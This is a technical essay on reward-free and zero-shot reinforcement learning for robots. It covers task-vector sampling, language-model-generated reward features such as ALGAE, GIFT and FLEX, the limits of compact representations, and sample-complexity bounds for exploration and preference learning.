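Reward-free pretraining depends on a distribution over tasks, even though it seems to meet both conditions for a task-agnostic method. It uses no population of reward functions, and nobody specifies the future tasks. But each training step needs a task vector z, which the program draws from some distribution. Each z represents a reward function, so a distribution over z is also a distribution over tasks. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of training "pseudo reward-free".

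Touati and Ollivier drew z from a rescaled Gaussian distribution. Yang and colleagues describe a standard normal distribution as a typical choice, which treats every direction in the space of task vectors as equally likely. They suspect this is one reason the frozen model does poorly, because the z found from preferences can lie far from the vectors of the labelled segments.

In their own experiments, they drew half the vectors uniformly from a sphere and used B(s) for recorded states s as the other half. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe the same mixture. Since z = B(s) is the task vector for reaching s, half of pretraining is practice at reaching recorded states. In the maze, most of those states are in the top left room.

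The choice makes a measurable difference. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, examined how much the value of different policies varies when z is a random vector of length one. On average, the variance is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the robot's possible behaviours differ along each of d directions. Suppose that they differ along only three directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With 50 numbers in z, the average variance is 3/50 = 0.06, and with 1,000 numbers it is 0.003. Most random tasks then make good and bad policies look nearly the same, and the noise in training hides what difference there is.

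Bendib and colleagues therefore take their task vectors from recorded behaviour. They add up the features along part of a trajectory, giving later states less weight, and scale the result to length one. They then fit a distribution to many such vectors and draw z from it. Compared with uniform sampling, this raised zero-shot scores by 20% on average, and mixing in uniform vectors generally lowered them. But the recordings probably contained some form of the test tasks, such as walking and jumping. The researchers say their distribution may underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded, so scores on unusual tasks could be lower than with uniform sampling.

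Other recent methods make different choices, most of which Di Ventura and colleagues describe:

| Method | What it trains on |
|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning | reaching particular states |
| HILP | moving in a given direction on a learned map, where distance stands for travel time |
| FRE | a mixture of goals, linear rewards and rewards from random neural networks |
| TD-JEPA | random weights on features that it learns at the same time |
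| PSM | a family of policies, without any rewards |

FRE (Functional Reward Encoding) has the most explicit assumption, because its designers list the kinds of reward they expect. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) also argues for choosing a distribution of rewards explicitly. PSM (Proto Successor Measure) comes closest to meeting the first condition. It doesn't sample task vectors, but it must search for a good policy once the reward is given, and someone still has to choose the family of policies it learns from.

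A designer can also build in knowledge of the tasks on purpose. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B on only those parts of the state that rewards will depend on, and for the video game Ms. Pac-Man they used only the character's position. For a robot that carries mugs, B could depend only on the mug's position. All of B's numbers could then encode distinctions such as height and distance from the laptop, but a later preference about speed would have no effect.

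## Taking the features from a language model

A designer who trains a representation only on the mug's position is using knowledge of what people will want from the robot. A pretrained language model contains a lot of this knowledge, because people have written so much about things like coffee spilling on laptops. Several recent methods take their features from such a model. They need only a few demonstrations or a one-sentence correction from the person, instead of answers to hundreds of similarity questions.

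### Features written as code

In ALGAE, an early method by Peng and colleagues, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024) writes each feature as a short program. The system starts with a person's demonstrations and an incomplete list of features. It fits weights to the listed features, finds the trajectory that scores best, and gives the model this trajectory and a demonstration. The model names one feature that explains the difference, such as distance from a laptop, and writes code to compute it. The system adds the feature to the list and repeats these steps until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

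The comparison with a demonstration makes a big difference. On a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, ALGAE scored 0.90 when a simulated arm had to carry coffee past a laptop to new places. The score was 0.53 when the model had to list all the features at once without seeing a demonstration, and it tended to include many irrelevant ones. But when the relevant feature was distance from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66, no better than the 0.67 from letting the model choose both features and weights by itself.

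The experiments also made it easy to decide when to stop, because the system could compare trajectories by their true features. A robot in a home would not have these, so a person would have to judge instead. *GRACE* (2025) extends the idea from single features to the whole reward function, which a language model writes in Python from expert demonstrations.

### GIFT: inferring the intent

A feature for distance from a laptop doesn't help when the table has a phone on it instead. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem, using the example of packing a bag for an art class. Someone shows the robot how to pack a paintbrush. The next time, the table has modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on it. The scrubber looks like a paintbrush and the word "toothbrush" resembles "paintbrush", but only the clay is an art supply.

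GIFT first learns an ordinary reward from the demonstrations. It then uses GPT-4o in three steps:

1. The model receives the demonstrations and, for contrast, shortest-path trajectories in the same scenes. Both are in the form of feature values over time, with a description of each feature. The model returns three possible motives in order of likelihood, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics.
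2. From these motives, the model produces yes-or-no questions that group the objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. For each object in a new scene, the model picks the training object that plays the same role, or labels the new object a "distractor". GIFT runs this step ten times and keeps the most common answer.

The reward for a new trajectory ξ′ is then

R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where f replaces each object with its match and leaves all positions and movements as they are. The reward R needs no retraining. Suppose that R is −2 times the height plus 4 times the distance from the laptop, and that the new table holds a phone and a wooden bowl. GIFT should match the phone to the laptop and label the bowl a distractor. A trajectory 0.1 metres above the table and 0.5 metres from the phone then scores 1.8, just as it would have with a laptop, and the position of the bowl makes no difference.

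Goodman objected that similarity means nothing until someone says in what respect things are similar. GIFT infers this from the demonstrations. If the person were setting aside painting supplies instead of art supplies, the clay would become a distractor, but watercolours would still match the paintbrush.

This also means that GIFT carries one preference over to new scenes but does not prepare the robot for other preferences. If the owner wants the mug high above the table tomorrow, they have to give new demonstrations and the robot has to learn a new reward, reusing only the language model.

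### Tests with unfamiliar objects

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated arm: carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects in all, and the test scenes contained objects that were not in the training scenes. The baselines matched objects by how similar they look (using the vision network DINO), by how similar their descriptions are (using the text network BERT), or by asking GPT-4o for matches without an inferred intent.

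The researchers measured how often each method picked the trajectory in a pair that the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The version without an intent is the most informative baseline because it uses the same language model as GIFT. It often labelled relevant objects as distractors, so the demonstrations must have supplied information beyond the model's common sense. The other two baselines were easier to beat. They rated a diamond ring as very similar to a paper ring and very different from a MacBook Pro, although someone who wants to store valuables would group the diamond ring with the MacBook Pro.

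On a physical Franka arm, with intents inferred from demonstrations on that arm, GIFT also favoured the clay for the bag and an iPhone for the drawer. But every true intent in these experiments was a short English phrase, such as "store valuables", which suits a method that has to express each intent in a sentence. In simulation, a program also generated the demonstrations from a known reward.

Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the matching can distort the reward:

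|R̃(ξ′) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L Σₜ (1 − K(f(s′ₜ), s′ₜ))

Here K is the similarity between a new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L limits how fast the reward can change as similarity falls. The formula offers limited reassurance because K comes from the language model. If the model wrongly matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, K is 1 and the formula puts the maximum error at zero. The formula also uses R(ξ′), the original reward applied directly to unfamiliar objects, a step GIFT is meant to avoid. The researchers say the formula offers only some intuition for their yes-or-no version of K.

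### Corrections in words

With FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the person watches the robot and types what is wrong. They also provide demonstrations, which the system uses only to learn the weights. GPT-4o edits the list of features in three steps. It adds a feature if the current ones don't explain the correction, broadens features that are too narrow, and removes irrelevant ones. For the correction about coffee and the laptop, it might add distance from the laptop, broaden this to all electronic devices, and remove distance from a bowl.

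The researchers tested the steps in a simple grid world where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove. The table shows average rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE (only adds features) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list, then removal | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
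| One prompt for the whole edit | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The last row uses the same language model as FLEX, so splitting the edit into steps accounts for much of the gain.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm with FLEX, ALGAE and the long-list method, giving five corrections with each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they wanted and for avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the long-list method, only the difference in understanding was significant. The experimenters had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can express a common preference in words the system can use, but not how well FLEX handles preferences of their own.

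### Telling the person what is unclear

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the language model has a smaller role. Merker and colleagues start with a list of features and several demonstrations, and look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot, the robot says that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The language model, GPT-5.2, first removes any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, and is instructed to leave out doubtful cases.

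In simulation, this approach generally learned the reward faster than asking about random features, even with four irrelevant objects on the table. In another study, 12 people taught a physical arm. The rewards improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the unclear feature. They got worse by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour instead, and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

These differences depended on the learning program's assumption that, after an explanation, people had concentrated on the named feature. When the researchers applied the same assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred them. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test the language model or the method for finding unclear features.

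The explanation was ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance from the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could.

The October follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses preference queries instead of further demonstrations. Merker and colleagues start with little certainty about the weights of unclear features and assume that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. This assumption is stronger for features that the language model rates as more likely to be irrelevant. In simulation, learning from this starting point did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when there were few queries.

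### The tasks in the training text

None of these methods requires the designer to specify a task distribution, but the language model's training text acts as one. The text reflects how often people write about different concerns, so the model readily suggests keeping coffee away from a laptop. Peng and colleagues describe the suggested feature as a sample from the model's prior, and Merker and colleagues use the model's judgments as a prior over which features matter. Both priors are in effect guesses about which tasks are likely. Nobody can list these guesses, and the people who wrote the text were not thinking about this robot or its owner.

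The second condition is easier to check for the robot's own training. GIFT, ALGAE and FLEX each learn from one person's data and use no population of reward functions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a simulated one. To learn how much a feature varies when people ignore it, the program generates demonstrations for every combination of features that someone might care about. However, the developers of the language models also train them on many people's judgments of which answers are better, so a large population of preferences went into GPT-4o before any of these methods used it.

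The prompts add assumptions of their own. GIFT prompts the model to explain why the person is doing the task, not just how the arm moves, and to think in terms of kinds of objects. For the robot arm, ALGAE prompts its model for a feature based on visible objects. If someone moves the arm slowly because a baby is sleeping in the next room, both systems will probably miss the reason, although a language model could easily suggest noise as a concern if the prompt allowed it.

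### Unspoken and unusual preferences

Some features are hard to put into words, such as subconscious visual cues and complex motion constraints. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and lets people attach physical markers to the objects that matter as well as describe them. Similarity queries also let people use a feature without naming it.

Language models may have particular trouble with knowledge people get through their bodies. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that a model trained only on text learned much about emotion, but its knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 newer models for the properties of abstract concepts and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. Neither study involved robots, but both are a reason for caution about a feature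 such as comfort, which depends on how close and how fast a robot arm feels to the person beside it.

Unusual preferences are a problem even when people can describe them. The FLEX paper says its method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour. In the study of calibrated features, about half the participants had their own variant of the common preference, so unusual preferences may not be rare.

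A clear correction can help, but the model may still generalize it too broadly. Suppose someone wants coffee kept away from a borrowed laptop but doesn't mind it near their own old phone. FLEX might apply the correction to all electronics, and the person would have to notice this and correct it again.

### Errors that don't show

Named features are easier to check than the unnamed numbers in a SIRL representation, but a person who only watches the robot may not notice a mistake. In one FLEX scenario, a phone overlaps with a laptop, so a robot with a feature only for the laptop avoids both, and the user is satisfied. The mistake appears only when someone removes the laptop.

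The researchers also tested each editing step separately on 105 trials. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of them, broadening in 5.7% and removing in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one error. The full method still earned nearly perfect rewards in the same scenarios, so many wrong edits probably had little effect on behaviour there, though they could matter more in a different room.

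Repeating a question, as GIFT does, reduces random errors, but the model may give the same wrong answer all ten times. GIFT doesn't estimate how reliable its matches are or withhold uncertain ones. It also relies on correct object descriptions, which the researchers supplied; a robot with a camera would first have to recognise the clay.

One way to limit the damage is to let the person's data override the model's answers. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) asked GPT-4o which of 19 numbers describing a scene mattered for an instruction. Deleting the others gave poor results, probably because the model had sometimes marked relevant numbers as irrelevant. Keeping all the numbers and penalising the reward for depending on the rejected ones worked better, so that strong evidence in the demonstrations could outweigh the penalty. However, this method needs a population of reward functions,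 with 40 preferences for training.

*Asking Smarter Questions* gives the person less power to overrule the language model. When the robot explains what it is unsure about, the program treats the person's answer as depending only on the features the robot named, so no number of answers can restore a feature that the language model removed as irrelevant. In their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the uncertain features matter to the person. It would have to ask before the language model filters the list, because the question would otherwise omit any features the model had wrongly removed.

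## What any compact representation must assume

Any representation that turns a long trajectory into a few numbers has to leave something out, however well it is trained. A better language model might avoid wrongly removing a feature that matters, but it would not remove this limit. Two short arguments show the consequences when we know nothing about future tasks.

### Behaviours with the same code

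Suppose that a representation gives trajectories A and B the same numbers, so φ(A) = φ(B). Then for every possible head R,

R(φ(A)) = R(φ(B))

Suppose a representation φ returns only height and distance from the laptop, and behaviours A and B match on both, but A is quiet and B is noisy. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that everyone chooses A half the time, although a household with a sleeping baby will choose A every time. More preference data cannot correct this prediction while φ stays frozen. A representation can therefore serve every possible reward only if it gives every behaviour a different code.

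A neural network that maps 2,037 numbers to a six-number code must give some different inputs the same code. This follows from a theorem in topology, because such networks are continuous functions. The trajectories a robot records may all have different codes, but nearly identical codes cause much the same problem. If two codes are 0.01 apart and the head's reward changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the two rewards differ by at most 0.1. The predicted probability that a person prefers either trajectory is then at most 52.5%.

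An engineer can easily write a code that keeps every behaviour distinct if the set of behaviours is limited. For example, the code could number 100 behaviours from 1 to 100, and a flexible enough head could turn those numbers into any reward. But the numbers don't show which behaviours have anything in common, so people have to supply all of that structure in their answers. An answer about behaviour 37 doesn't help to predict what a person thinks of behaviour 38. The 100 behaviours can come in 100! different orders and each answer conveys at most one bit, so finding a person's order takes at least 525 preference queries in the worst case. The robot then has to start again for the next person.

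### Six features for 100 behaviours

The second argument is about how much of a typical reward a short representation misses. A reward over n behaviours can be written as a list r of n numbers. With d features and a linear head, the robot can produce only weighted sums of the features, and the closest of these to r is Πr, the projection of r onto their span.

Now suppose that rewards have no preferred direction. For example, each behaviour's reward might be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Along any direction in the n-dimensional space of rewards, r then has an average squared component of σ². There are n perpendicular directions, and the features cover d of them, so

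E‖Πr‖² / E‖r‖² = dσ² / nσ² = d/n

Six features for 100 behaviours capture 6% of the reward's squared size on average, whichever six the designer chooses. If rewards are normally distributed, the closest fit would order at most about 58% of pairs of behaviours correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, proves a version of this for rewards on state-action pairs. With n pairs and d independent features, the expected squared error in representing the reward is n − d for any choice of features. A designer therefore couldn't use this error to tell good features from bad ones, even with samples of such rewards.

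The d/n result applies only to linear heads. A neural network can compute more complicated functions of the same six numbers, but if the rewards of different behaviours are unrelated, it can only memorise the answers it has received.

### Why human rewards are easier

People's rewards don't look like this. Someone who likes one path for carrying a mug will usually like a slightly different one about as much, and many of the things people want from a robot arm reflect a few concerns, such as spills and collisions.

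To include this structure, let C = E[rrᵀ], where the average runs over the rewards that people will actually have. The eigenvalues of C, from λ₁ (the largest) down to λₙ, measure the average squared size of the rewards along n perpendicular directions. The best d features capture a share of

(λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Suppose six of the 100 eigenvalues are 10 and the rest are 0.1. The right six features then capture 60 of 69.4, or 86%.

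However, C is an average over tasks, so choosing these six features requires some knowledge of the task distribution. This knowledge can be implicit, coming from the tasks a labeller has in mind or from the normal distribution that forward-backward training often uses for its task vectors. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the six features could lie entirely along the small directions and capture only 0.6 out of 69.4, less than 1%.

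If we hold the features fixed and average over every orientation of C, the captured share is again d/n. Features that capture more than 6% for some families of rewards must therefore capture less for others.

Some assumptions are much safer than others. The assumption that similar motions should get similar rewards is usually reasonable, and it covers far more tasks than a list of kitchen chores would. But even it fails when two mugs follow almost the same path and one hits the laptop while the other just misses.

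### The best features for unknown tasks

The squared error weights every part of a reward equally, although some parts have more effect on what the robot should do. As in the example with three places for a mug, adding the same amount to the reward everywhere doesn't change the best policy, so a feature that records this constant improves the fit but doesn't help the robot choose actions.

Ollivier therefore asks which features lead to the best behaviour. In his setting, a penalty keeps the robot close to a reference policy, such as the one that produced its recordings. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice in the same state. The best features are the reward functions with the largest advantages for their size, meaning those where the choice of action matters most.

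He calculates the best features for three distributions of rewards:

- an independent random reward for every combination of state and action, known as white noise
- a reward for reaching one random goal
- a random number of goals, each with its own positive or negative reward

The best features are the same for all three, and they depend on how the environment works, the reference policy and γ, the discount on later rewards. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, they describe slow variations over long distances, such as which end of the table the mug is at. When γ is 0, they describe differences between the actions available in the same state, because nothing after the next action counts.

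Choosing features this way still requires an assumption about tasks. The calculation depends on the rewards only through E[rrᵀ], which is the same for the three distributions except for its scale and, in the third, a constant term that doesn't affect which features are best. If most owners cared about the laptop and hardly anyone cared about the rest of the table, E[rrᵀ] would be different and the best features could change. The result does show that it matters surprisingly little whether rewards are spread over many states or concentrated on a few goals.

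It also relies on a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. Forward-backward representations are close to these features but generally not identical to them.

A short task vector also represents different rewards identically. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given task vector is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share that vector. If as many of those rewards favour closeness to the laptop as oppose it, the robot should ignore its distance from the laptop.

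Average performance across future tasks depends on how likely each reward is. The usual procedure is to project a new reward onto the features and act on the projection. Ollivier shows that this is the best choice on average if rewards are white noise, but generally not if they are random goals. Designers who use the procedure are therefore implicitly assuming white noise, though they may never have considered a distribution of rewards. Ollivier recommends training on a mixture of broad reward distributions, partly because smooth or white-noise rewards alone can lead to unexpectedly narrow features.

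### Neutral about what?

Treating all rewards as equally likely, which a designer might do to avoid favouring any task, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, where they study a robot that watches an expert and then has to act in a new environment. Many different rewards would explain what the expert did, so the robot needs a way to choose among them. One common approach is to average over them, starting from the prior their proof covers, which makes every value between −1 and 1 equally likely for each combination of state and action.

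For example, a robot can take a mug to a left table with one free place or to a right table with two. The value of each place is an independent random number between −1 and 1, so each is the best of the three with probability 1/3. A policy specifies which table to go to and which place to use at the right table, even if the robot never goes there. The two policies that go right are each optimal with probability 1/3, and the two that go left are each optimal with probability 1/6. A prior that treats all three places the same therefore makes the policies that go right more likely to be optimal.

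We could instead give each of the four policies a probability of 1/4. The left place would then be best half the time, and each place on the right a quarter of the time. No prior here can be uniform over both places and policies, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

Lazzati and Metelli use priors that give equal weight to all the relevant policies. To do this, they limit the values and advantages that rewards lead to, rather than the rewards themselves, and give equal weight to every reward within those limits. The policies have equal weight only in the environment for which someone constructs the prior, and the same prior may favour some policies in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that experts' rewards follow such a distribution, and use it only as a mathematical tool for choosing among the rewards that fit the data.

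The average of the remaining rewards, which they call the reward centroid, has a very simple formula. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for every other action there. For a standard model of an expert who acts with some randomness, it is

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

where π_E(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If the expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their rewards are −0.22 and −1.61.

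With this prior, the robot learns to reward whatever the expert did without learning why. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, when the agent was moved to a world where the arrow actions had the opposite effect, it mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the places the expert had visited. This is a sensible default when the demonstrations are the only information available. But watching an expert carry a mug around a laptop would teach the robot nothing about a laptop in a different place, unless the designer also assumed that people might care about the mug's distance from the laptop.

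### Exploring before anyone knows the reward

Some methods have guarantees that hold for every possible reward, but they need more data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), an agent explores without a reward and then receives any number of reward functions. For each one, it must find a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data.

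Their algorithm first learns, for each state and time step, a policy that reaches that state at that step as often as possible. Missing states that are almost impossible to reach does little harm, because they contribute very little to any policy's total reward. The algorithm then runs policies picked at random from this set, estimates from the results where each action leads, and uses the estimates to plan for each reward.

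*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies an agent that explores first and later has to learn N tasks. After exploring, the agent gets samples of each task's reward for the moves it has already recorded, but not the full reward functions. Its exploration algorithm ignores rewards and gives a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

The table compares how many episodes of exploration each setting takes, leaving out constants and minor terms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode:

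| What the agent must be ready for | Enough episodes | Minimum for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| N later tasks | log(N)H⁵SA/ε² | log(N)H²SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |

Preparing for every reward takes S times as many episodes as learning one known reward, apart from the gap in H. With a known reward, the agent only needs to know how good the results of each action are on average, and small errors in the probabilities of different next states can cancel out. If any reward may come later, one might depend on exactly the probabilities the agent got wrong. Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound with an environment in which each action leads to many states with nearly equal probability. To do well on every reward, the agent has to learn these probabilities individually.

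Because of the extra factor, including things just in case they matter can greatly increase the minimum. If an engineer adds ten levels of noise to the description of each state, S becomes ten times as large. The minimum then becomes ten times as large for a known reward and 100 times as large for every possible reward.

Preparing for N tasks requires much less exploration, because the factor of S becomes log N. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only triples the minimum amount. The reduction disappears only when N grows exponentially with the number of states. The designer has to set N in advance but doesn't have to specify the tasks, which can be anything. Zhang and colleagues also show that no fixed amount of exploration is enough for unlimited tasks if the agent sees only samples of their rewards, because it has to estimate each new reward function from the same data.

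Later work has removed most of the gap between the two columns. According to *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), exploring for a moderate number of fixed rewards takes no more episodes than learning a single known one, up to logarithmic factors. Covering all rewards at once still takes S times as many episodes.

None of these methods needs a task distribution or a population of reward functions. The merging argument doesn't apply to them because they treat every state separately, but the number of episodes they need therefore grows with the number of states, S. Someone also still has to decide what counts as a state, and a description that leaves out noise level merges quiet states with loud ones. Treating every state separately is practical only in small problems. For a robot arm with 97 numbers in each state, even ten levels for each number would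 give 10⁹⁷ states.

States can be described by d features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports that one method that does this needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, however many states there are. This again raises the question of where the features come from.

### How many answers people must give

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration, which takes the robot's time, from preference labelling, which takes a person's. They have the robot collect all its behaviour data before anyone gives any labels, and they prove how many labels are then enough.

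The program first explores the environment to learn how it works. It then looks for pairs of policies whose average features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. If the pairs so far have differed mainly in height, the next pair might differ in laptop distance. The robot runs both policies in each pair once, a person says which trajectory they prefer, and the program fits the weights under the Bradley-Terry model. It then computes a policy for the fitted reward. The same trajectories can serve many people and tasks, as long as their rewards use the same features.

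The number of answers that is enough grows as

κ²d² / ε²

if we leave out logarithms, the length of a trajectory and limits on the size of the features and weights. The number of states doesn't appear. An earlier method of this kind asked for labels while it explored, so it needed more answers in environments with more states. Zhan and colleagues need as many trajectories as that method, but people have to label far fewer of them.

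The factor κ measures how little can be learned from a comparison when one trajectory is much better than the other. People then almost always choose the better one, so their answers barely show how large the difference is. κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(x), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and x ranges over the possible differences in reward. If total rewards run from 0 to 1, κ is about 5. If they run from 0 to 10, it is about 22,000, and the formula uses its square. The researchers suggest asking people to compare single actions instead, because one action usually changes the result much less than a whole trajectory. This requires people to judge how well things would go after each action if the robot acted perfectly from then on, which may be hard for someone who doesn't know the robot.

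The theorem assumes that the features are known, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that the features and weights are bounded. Zhan and colleagues say that learning the reward requires some assumption about its structure. The guarantee doesn't apply if a relevant feature is missing.

The framework allows a separate feature for every combination of state and action, which leaves nothing out. An environment with 100 states and five actions would then have 500 features, and the number of answers in the guarantee would be almost 7,000 times as large as with six well-chosen features.
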